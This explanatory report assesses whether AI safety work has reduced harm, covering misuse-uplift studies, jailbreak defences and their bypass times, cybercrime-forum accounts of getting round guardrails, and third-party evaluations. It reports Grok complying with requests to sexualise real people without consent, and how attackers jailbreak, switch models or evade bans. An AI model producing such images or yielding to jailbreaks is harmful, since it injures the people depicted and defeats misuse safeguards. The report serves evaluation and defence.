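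Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Of the 57 novices in their study, 10 alternated between working with and without models, and 47 worked in one condition only. The study was only partly randomised. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with models.

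Zhang and colleagues also conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, because 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The figure comes from automated analysis of what participants wrote, mostly in free text, so a person who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. Participants were also answering test questions, which may look less suspicious than a real plan. However, they could use several companies' models at once, as a real wrongdoer could.

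Neither study compared people using the same models with and without refusals. Companies' trials have tended to be smaller and to test something else. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tested whether the company's new model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a competing model. This is a sensible way to measure what a release adds to the tools people already have, but the result was not statistically significant, and the groups used different models as well as different safeguards.

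Even when a chatbot refuses, refusal training may not be the cause. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested biology assistants that had an extra checking program between the model and the user, using matched sets of harmless and riskier questions. In the two set-ups that best distinguished the riskier questions from the harmless ones, the model's provider had already blocked the riskier ones 55 percentage points more often before the checking program ran. The program added nothing to this gap in one set-up and narrowed it by 4 points in the other. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals could have credited the wrong safeguard. The 55-point gap may reflect both refusal training and the provider's own filters.

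Estimates of how uplift translates into actual harm rely on forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If they are right, a safeguard that removed all of that uplift would only halve the risk. Their record on the simpler question of how many people would complete the laboratory tasks is not encouraging. In a survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of people with models to complete the core tasks and 12% of those without.

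### Grok's images in January 2026

The closest thing to a natural experiment, in which events create a comparison that researchers couldn't have arranged, involves images altered by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs.

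Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's X account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at about three million, based on a random sample of 20,000, but it used a broad definition and also counted images of men and children. According to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not look at the original photographs or determine whether anyone had consented.

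Grok's restrictions were weak both before and after Musk's post, so publicity explains the 14-fold rise better than any change in what Grok would refuse. A safeguard's value depends heavily on how many people try to do what it prevents, and that number can change in a day.

X then tightened the rules twice. On January 8 it let only paying users request images from Grok's account, which Conger and colleagues say reduced the number of images significantly. But CNN (2026) found that anyone could still alter a picture with X's "edit image" button or use Grok's separate website. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced on January 14 that it would block requests to undress real people. The measures included blocking such images in places where they are illegal.

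The best independent comparison is *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics. It reports that about half of the images in a sample of 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing. On January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. If the account had posted the same number of images each day, the number of revealing images would have fallen by at least 80%. If the daily total had also halved, the fall would have been at least 90%.

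Refusal training can't be given much credit for the falling share. AI Forensics took its second measurement before X's blocks of January 14 could have had much effect. By then X had put up a paywall, but that didn't block users who paid. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, which may have frightened some users. Others may have grown bored. X may also have changed Grok's behaviour without announcing it, but we can't tell from the falling share whether it did.

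Direct tests are more informative about the model. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tried to get Grok to make such images after the new restrictions, sometimes telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 prompts (82%), according to TechStory, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a later batch. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The Independent reported that Reuters couldn't tell whether the company had changed anything.

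The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Differences between the products' users can't explain the result, because each product got much the same requests. This is good evidence that companies can prevent their products from fulfilling image requests like these, though an outsider can't tell whether the model was trained to refuse or a filter blocked the request.

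The comparison is also relevant to the sceptic's claim that any company with a product to sell would have built such safeguards without safety research. Three of the four companies had them. xAI could have copied the others, but it tightened its rules only after an international outcry. Until then, neither commercial incentives nor the existence of the research had been enough to make it do so.

#### Where the users went

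People who could no longer get an image from Grok's account on X could go elsewhere, including to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics found that the website and app produced far more explicit images than the account did, including full nudity. Desmarais (2026) reported that in mid-January a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed. Neither finding shows how many of the website's users had come from X.

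There are also many "nudify" sites, which exist to undress people in photographs. Ten leading ones had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 40 million unique visitors a month. These figures can't be used to measure how traffic changed after X's restrictions, because they cover different sites and the first counts visits rather than unique visitors. Weekly traffic to the same sites through December and January would be much more useful.

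A related case suggests that displacement can be large. In 2025, one of the best-known deepfake pornography sites shut down as a US federal law against such images was about to pass. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography. Both sharing of deepfakes and requests for them increased.

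People who join such forums are probably more determined than people who typed requests under strangers' photographs because others were doing it. Displacement from X may therefore have been smaller. An image made privately may also do less damage than one posted publicly under a woman's own picture, unless its maker shares it.

X could answer much of this by publishing daily counts of requests, separating those the model refused from those a filter blocked. Counts by country would let researchers compare places where X blocked images by location with places where it did not, but this would measure the effect of the location blocks and the laws behind them, not refusals. Evidence about the victims would still be missing. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe such harms are "remains limited".

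### Replies to people in distress

Displacement should matter less for people in a mental health crisis, who mostly aren't trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. For these users, the safeguard is also usually to give a better answer, not to refuse outright.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the change reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives test results by subject. The last column is calculated from the other two:

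| Subject | Replies that met the rules, before | After | Fall in replies that broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |

Replies about suicide, where a bad answer may be most dangerous, improved least, partly because they were already the best. Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, an older model. This is a smaller improvement than the headline figure, though the two figures may have different baselines.

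OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the tests, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful replies became less common in 2025, but their estimate doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's test results, because they took their ChatGPT rates from those results.

These figures don't measure what happened to the users. A user can come to harm after a reply that every clinician approves of, or ignore a terrible reply and phone a friend. Researchers could look for a change in emergency visits after October 3, but the new model became the default for everyone at about the same time, and only a small share of those visits would involve a chatbot. OpenAI would have learned more by giving the update to a random half of users first and asking both halves, with their consent, whether they had sought help.

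A May 2026 update from OpenAI deals with danger that becomes clear only from signs spread across many messages. In the company's internal tests of everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the new "safety summaries". This is a useful check for side effects, but it isn't evidence that the summaries made anyone safer.

Safety research deserves only part of the credit for any good these changes did. It helped develop the training method, but clinicians helped decide what a good reply was. Without the research, OpenAI might instead have trained the model to imitate the same clinicians' answers.

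### Grading the links

| Link | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding to technique | Strong | Several companies made the method work on their own models |
| Technique to adoption | Strong | Companies described their training, but imitation might have given them refusals just as early |
| Adoption to model behaviour | Moderate | Three chatbots declined every prompt that Reuters sent, and ChatGPT's replies to people in distress improved in OpenAI's tests. Filters may explain some of this |
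| Model behaviour to user behaviour | Weak | Revealing images from Grok's account became less common, but after a paywall and a public outcry. Few novices mentioned trouble with safeguards |
| User behaviour to harm | Almost none | There are forecasts about outbreaks, but no count of people whom refusals protected |

On Mayne's scale, the evidence reaches the second of three levels, direct influence. The research changed what engineers at AI companies did, and some evidence suggests that their models behave better as a result. The evidence does not reach the third level because none of these studies measured what happened to users or victims.

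The grades don't measure how many months earlier refusals came into use because of the research. That number may be close to zero for simple refusals, if Facebook's work in 2020 is a fair guide to what companies could have done by imitation. It could be much larger for subtler behaviour, such as recognising that a person asking an ordinary question is in danger.

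## Have defences against jailbreaks reduced harm?

A refusal does not prevent harm if the user can get round it with a different prompt, so developers have added defences against jailbreaks. There is slightly better evidence on whether these defences reduce harm than there is for refusal training, because researchers have read what people on cybercrime forums wrote when their jailbreaks stopped working.

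GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, sorts current safeguards into five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model further to behave safely, monitor its use, control who gets access, and evaluate it before release. To defend against jailbreaks, they mainly train models against known attacks, use classifiers to check requests and answers, and ban accounts. Bans also require human investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators follow up signals from detection tools and outside partners, work out what the user was doing and sometimes who the user was, close the accounts, and use what they learn to improve the other safeguards.

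### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a chatbot may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list allowed questions about household chemicals and ruled out help with obtaining restricted ones. A language model wrote example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

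The tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed and correct answers. If a project needed 20 answers and a jailbreak had a 90% chance of getting each one, the novice would get all 20 about 12% of the time. With a 60% chance, that would fall to about once in 27,000 attempts. Real people can try again or look elsewhere, so the true difference is smaller. Sharma and colleagues expect that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce the danger from such weapons "once these risks become substantial", but they don't claim that harm has already fallen.

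Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it with jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. These figures are for a different version from the one that withstood the human attackers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that people had found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme for the first generation.

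*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four versions of a defence against jailbreaks. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
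| Reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap check, then full check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version starts with a probe, which tests the chatbot's internal signals using very little compute, and sends about one exchange in 18 to a full classifier. The clearest improvement is its low cost, which Anthropic says adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

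The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker, because there were so few jailbreaks. If the first and final versions were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

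Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is 32% when measured against the first-generation system in the table.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would refuse 500 requests in every million. If one request in a million came from somebody planning a chemical attack, at least 499 of those refusals would affect other people. That may be acceptable to prevent a mass killing, but it would be harder to justify for a filter against petty fraud.

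### Why hours are a better measure than breaks

Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* warns policymakers that no method of preventing misuse is wholly reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this, since the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Defences have made no progress if they are judged only by whether experts can break a system.

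Measuring how long a jailbreak takes gives a different answer. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. Jailbreaking another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

The effort a jailbreak takes matters because most people give up. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help, and 800 of them would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak but only 20 would spend seven hours. If all of them were as skilled as the institute's expert, 800 would break the earlier system and 20 would break the later one. Most are less skilled, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

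People who succeed in jailbreaking a model may also get worse answers from it. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak lowered a model's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

But only one person has to do the work if that person shares the method. How quickly companies block a published jailbreak therefore matters as much as how long it takes to find:

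Share of time a public jailbreak is available = time it survives ÷ (time it survives + time to find the next one)

If people need four weeks to find each new jailbreak and a company takes six months to block it, a working jailbreak is available 87% of the time. If the company blocks each one in a week, the figure falls to 20%.

The 40-fold difference also comes from only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) needing five hours to get past defences against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A scammer is therefore likely to face much weaker defences than somebody asking about a virus. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot,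 so at least one company may have extended its stronger defences beyond biology.

Automation could make these hours less meaningful. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Unlike many safety scores, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem to rise just because models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The institute thinks models differ mostly because of how much effort companies put into their defences.

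The non-profit FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. They jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These figures are for an attacker with little expertise, so a skilled one might spend less.

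Because attackers can switch to cheaper targets, the $14,000 barrier mainly prevents misuse that needs something those targets can't provide. The UK institute likewise claims only that strong defences delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

### What people on cybercrime forums wrote

The best evidence about real users comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words related to AI, and found 97,895 threads started between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 10, 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one of the researchers went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

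In the early months, some forum users jailbroke mainstream chatbots. Many were also excited about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as having no restrictions. After late 2024, users became frustrated and said that jailbreaks had become harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter restrictions than American models.

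Discussion then moved to open models that people could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working. But these models were slower, much less capable and demanding to run.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale, even though determined people can get past them. They see another sign of this in the trade in fake nude images, where one seller charged $1 a picture in 2023. Few people would have paid if anybody could make the images with an ordinary chatbot. They suggest tracking these prices to measure how well guardrails work. That would be cheap, but prices also depend on demand, competition between sellers and the risk of arrest.

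### Friction, or tools that were no use?

The forum posts are good evidence that the guardrails hindered users, because the users were complaining to one another and weren't trying to impress a company. They also settled for worse models, which would make little sense if the better ones had been easy to jailbreak.

However, the finding comes from reading rather than counting, so it doesn't show what share of users had trouble. A language model selected 2,603 of the 3,203 threads (81%) because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. Hughes and colleagues warn that this part of the sample would be misleading on its own.

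The forum evidence does not by itself show that there was less crime. People with a working jailbreak had good reason to keep quiet, because companies block the ones they learn about. The forums may therefore show only how long public jailbreaks last, while private ones may survive for months. Hughes and colleagues reply that if anybody had found something valuable, they would expect others to be selling it or writing guides to it. This argument is reasonable for novices, who rely on such products, but less convincing for state groups and organised gangs, which the study did not cover.

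AI may also have been of little use to these people. Novices could already get ready-made scripts that worked, and skilled users mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which doesn't require a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also found no significant evidence that dark AI had helped anyone, and one service's apparent developers admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. If a chatbot with no restrictions did not turn novices into capable criminals, restricting other chatbots can't have prevented much of this kind of crime. The comparison is imperfect because some of the unrestricted tools used weaker models.

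Bayes' theorem illustrates why the evidence supports the claim that guardrails cause difficulty more strongly than the claim that they prevented crime. Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing complaints and a move to worse models if guardrails cause real difficulty, and a 15% chance if they don't. Seeing both would raise an evaluator's confidence in the first claim from 50% to 84%. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance of seeing little AI-driven crime if guardrails prevented it, and an 80% chance if the tools were useless anyway. Seeing little of it would raise confidence in the second claim from 50% to only 53%. These probabilities are guesses, but the second pair should be close because both explanations predict little AI-driven crime.

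Constitutional classifiers can't have started the frustration, which began in late 2024, before Sharma and colleagues published their method in January 2025. The classifiers also targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the forum users were interested in fraud and hacking. Refusal training, quick fixes for published jailbreaks and account bans are more likely causes, but the study can't separate their effects.

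The situation may also have changed since the data ended. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency linked the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. It said attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The agency went further in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

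If capable models are now available without effective guardrails, it is harder to argue that AI is no use to criminals. But it is also more likely that criminals blocked by a guarded chatbot will switch to one of these models and do the same harm anyway.

### The misuse that companies caught

Company reports describe people the forum study would have missed. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective", but also described a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that created false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

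These cases show that safeguards did not keep everyone out. They don't contradict the claim that guardrails discourage novices, because a state agency can spend weeks on work that a novice would abandon. They also can't show how often the defences fail, since they include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

Which models people misused is more informative. The 2026 cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, none involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. We would expect this if Fable's defences worked as well as FAR.AI's tests suggest. But Fable was newer, so people had less time to misuse it, and anybody skilled enough to get past its classifiers might also have avoided detection. Comparing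 rates of misuse in random samples of conversations with each model would help to test these explanations.

There is even less evidence about bans. Hughes and colleagues found people actively trading chatbot accounts and asking for help evading bans, so a banned user with money can often come back. The price of a replacement account would at least show how much a ban costs the user.

### How far the evidence reaches

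| Link | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding to technique | Strong | Anthropic built working classifiers and greatly reduced their cost |
| Technique to adoption | Mixed | Some companies use strong defences, but two of the four models that FAR.AI tested broke for under $300 |
| Adoption to model behaviour | Strong for biological misuse, weaker elsewhere | Experts needed hours to break the best-defended systems on biology, but sometimes only minutes on other subjects |
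| Model behaviour to user behaviour | Moderate for cybercrime, almost none for weapons | Forum users complained and turned to worse models |
| User behaviour to harm | Almost none | Nobody has counted the victims spared, and unrestricted tools seem to have helped novices little |

As with refusal training, this supports a claim of direct influence, because the researchers' work changed what some companies built. The forum study adds some evidence about users, but it can't be combined with the classifier results to link the research to effects on users. This is because the classifier tests cover weapons and measure only the model's behaviour, while the forum study covers cybercrime and can't identify which defence, or whose research, caused the difficulty.

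### Would companies have built the defences anyway?

Anthropic staff developed the classifiers, so there is little doubt that the research led to the product. They were acting on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to reduce the risk of misuse as its models become more capable. They also drew on earlier safety work, including the research on what happens inside models that led to the low-compute probe. Outside testers contributed too. The UK AI Security Institute says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

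Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that all the companies in this industry group set out safeguards after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The commitments could explain why companies wanted a defence, but the companies still needed a method that worked, so the commitments and the method could both have contributed.

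OpenAI's defences offer some evidence about what would have happened without Anthropic's research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar system at OpenAI, in which a classifier that uses little compute looks for dangerous topics and one that uses more examines what the first one flags. If OpenAI developed this independently, Anthropic's work may have brought such defences forward by only a few months. But OpenAI described its system in 2025, so its engineers could have read Sharma and colleagues' paper first. Dated design documents would show whether they designed the system before the paper appeared.

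FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies would not have built strong defences without safety research. In July 2026, 18 months after Sharma and colleagues published, two of the four models were still easy to break. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Companies that don't adopt published methods would probably have been slow to invent them.

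A company interested only in sales would also have had little reason to start work on a classifier that added 23.7% to computing costs and annoyed some customers. Once it had the classifier, it would have had a commercial reason to make it cheaper to run. Safety research therefore deserves more credit for the early, expensive version than for the later savings.

It is less clear that a developer without a good classifier would release its model unguarded instead of delaying it. Sharma and colleagues wanted safeguards that would "enable the wide deployment" of models with advanced scientific abilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

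Research that improves the classifiers will lead companies to release those models earlier. Any misuse that gets past the classifiers during the extra months of availability counts against the research, unless the same people would have done equal damage with another company's model.

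## Have evaluations reduced harm?

An evaluation, unlike a filter, prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and companies use the results in their decisions.

For a test of a new model, the steps multiply:

Harm avoided = chance the model is dangerous × chance the test reveals it × chance the result changes the decision × share of the harm that the new decision prevents × harm if nobody acts

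Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause $1 billion of damage. If it is, a safety test would reveal the danger 80% of the time, the company would respond by changing its plans half the time, and the change would prevent half the damage. On average, the test would prevent $20 million of damage. Even an accurate test would prevent none if the company would have released the same model with the same safeguards whatever the result, or if its own staff had already found the problem.

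### What companies did about the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines whether evaluation results change decisions. Stephen Casper and three colleagues gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public signs that companies or governments had responded.

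| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |

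The other 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 86.0%, had no such response. That figure depends heavily on what counted as a response. The company had to publicly describe a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the evaluation. A vague promise to do better would not count, nor would a real fix that the company made quietly or announced without crediting anyone.

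Very different behaviour could therefore produce the same result. The study would find a response to 14% of the problems if companies fixed 14% and credited the testers every time, or if they fixed 70% and credited the testers for one fix in five. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, because describing a fix can show attackers where to look. But they also like to advertise good behaviour, so their silence is weak evidence that they did nothing. Casper and colleagues conclude only that they found limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

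The study may also miss the most successful tests. If a tester privately reports a weakness and the company fixes it before release, there may be no adverse finding left to publish. The UK AI Security Institute says it exposed dozens of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards, which could include cases like this.

The 25 documented responses can't be counted as 25 reductions in harm, because a company can block one jailbreak and leave a close variant working, or announce a fix it had already planned. If half of the 25 fixes worked, and companies would have made half of those anyway, outside testing would have made products safer in about six of the 179 cases. Attackers might never have tried to exploit some of those six weaknesses.

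Some evaluators mainly aim to inform governments. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, so a result that changed a law could be a success even if it changed no model. Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

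They compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. If companies had to respond to every serious finding, anyone repeating the study would no longer have to guess what a company's lack of response meant.

Making the tests compulsory would not be enough to ensure that they reduce harm. Under a proposed framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and the developer could still go ahead if the centre missed a deadline.

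Government decisions can also be hard to count. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the American government already has a framework for evaluating which models companies can release, and that almost nobody knows what is in it. A test under that framework could stop a dangerous release without any public record.

### Fixes before release

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a rare case where outsiders can follow a finding from the test to the fix. The UK AI Security Institute considered it the most capable model on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to offer the model to everyone and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards in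 six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

OpenAI said it had dealt with the weakness, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

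This is reasonable evidence that the finding changed what OpenAI did, since the company said it had addressed the problem. It is weaker evidence that the change made much difference. OpenAI's other testers might have found the same jailbreak a week later, and blocking one method doesn't show how long the next will take to find. The institute could have easily tested this by giving the same experts the launch version and timing them again. If they had jailbroken it in six hours again, that would have suggested that OpenAI had blocked one method and little else, while 60 hours would have been a real improvement.

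Transformer does not claim that the model was dangerous, and notes that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans accounts.

Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 and gave their test results as the reason, so the link between test and decision is clearer in this case. But the evidence that those safeguards prevented harm is no better than the evidence for jailbreak defences in general.

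Outside testers have prompted changes after release too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading models, attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and expected the company to revise the public version. A more accurate report helps outsiders judge the risk but doesn't change the model.

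Even a verified fix can stop working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), independent evaluators mostly test models with safeguards already on. If they could run the same test with and without them, they could at least measure how much the safeguards change the model's behaviour.

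### The model that Anthropic held back

The best candidate for an evaluation that prevented harm is Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company restricted access to the model, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos to secure their own software, so defenders got it before the public did. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

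Here the decision was large and costly, and Anthropic gave a dangerous ability as its reason. But marketing may also explain the decision. Transformer quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggesting that warnings like Anthropic's were "incredible marketing". Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch AI's review suggests that the danger was real, but a company can also market a real danger. Release plans from before and after the tests would help to show which explanation is right. If Anthropic had been preparing an ordinary launch until the results came in, the tests very probably changed the decision.

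Whether keeping Mythos back prevented any attacks depends on how much of a head start it gave defenders. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out cyberattacks, and OpenAI offered it to the general public that same month. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use with safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). So the value of keeping Mythos back depends partly on whether the fix to GPT-5.5 worked, which nobody outside OpenAI could verify. If it failed, an attacker willing to spend a few hours on a jailbreak could have had nearly the same help within weeks.

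The head start was also uneven, and attackers who find one target well defended can choose another. CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks, reportedly had no access to Mythos. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage.

To show that the restriction prevented attacks, an evaluator would first need a dated list of the flaws that organisations found with Mythos and patched. The evaluator would then need to estimate how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Counting attacks on machines that still lack the patch would overestimate this number, because attackers study patches to learn what was broken. A better guide is how often others independently discover a flaw while it is still secret.

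Suppose defenders patched 200 serious flaws during the head start, and attackers would otherwise have used 5% of them in ten attacks. If everybody had received Mythos on the same day, defenders might still have patched half of those flaws in time. In that case, the restriction would have prevented only five of the ten attacks.

Evaluators could also compare break-ins at organisations inside and outside the programme, before and after April. They would have to allow for the likelihood that Anthropic chose organisations with unusually good security teams, and for attackers switching targets from one group to the other. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency has seen since September doesn't show whether the head start helped, because there might have been more attacks without it.

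### Who influences whom

With both Mythos and the 2025 biological safeguards, companies acted on their own tests. Such internal tests make up most of the evaluations that companies cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

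Casper and colleagues studied only outside findings, so the Belfer Center's result doesn't cover internal tests. Internal tests may well change more decisions, since the people who run them can talk to decision-makers months before release. But they leave less public evidence, and staff have a harder time publishing a result that their employer dislikes.

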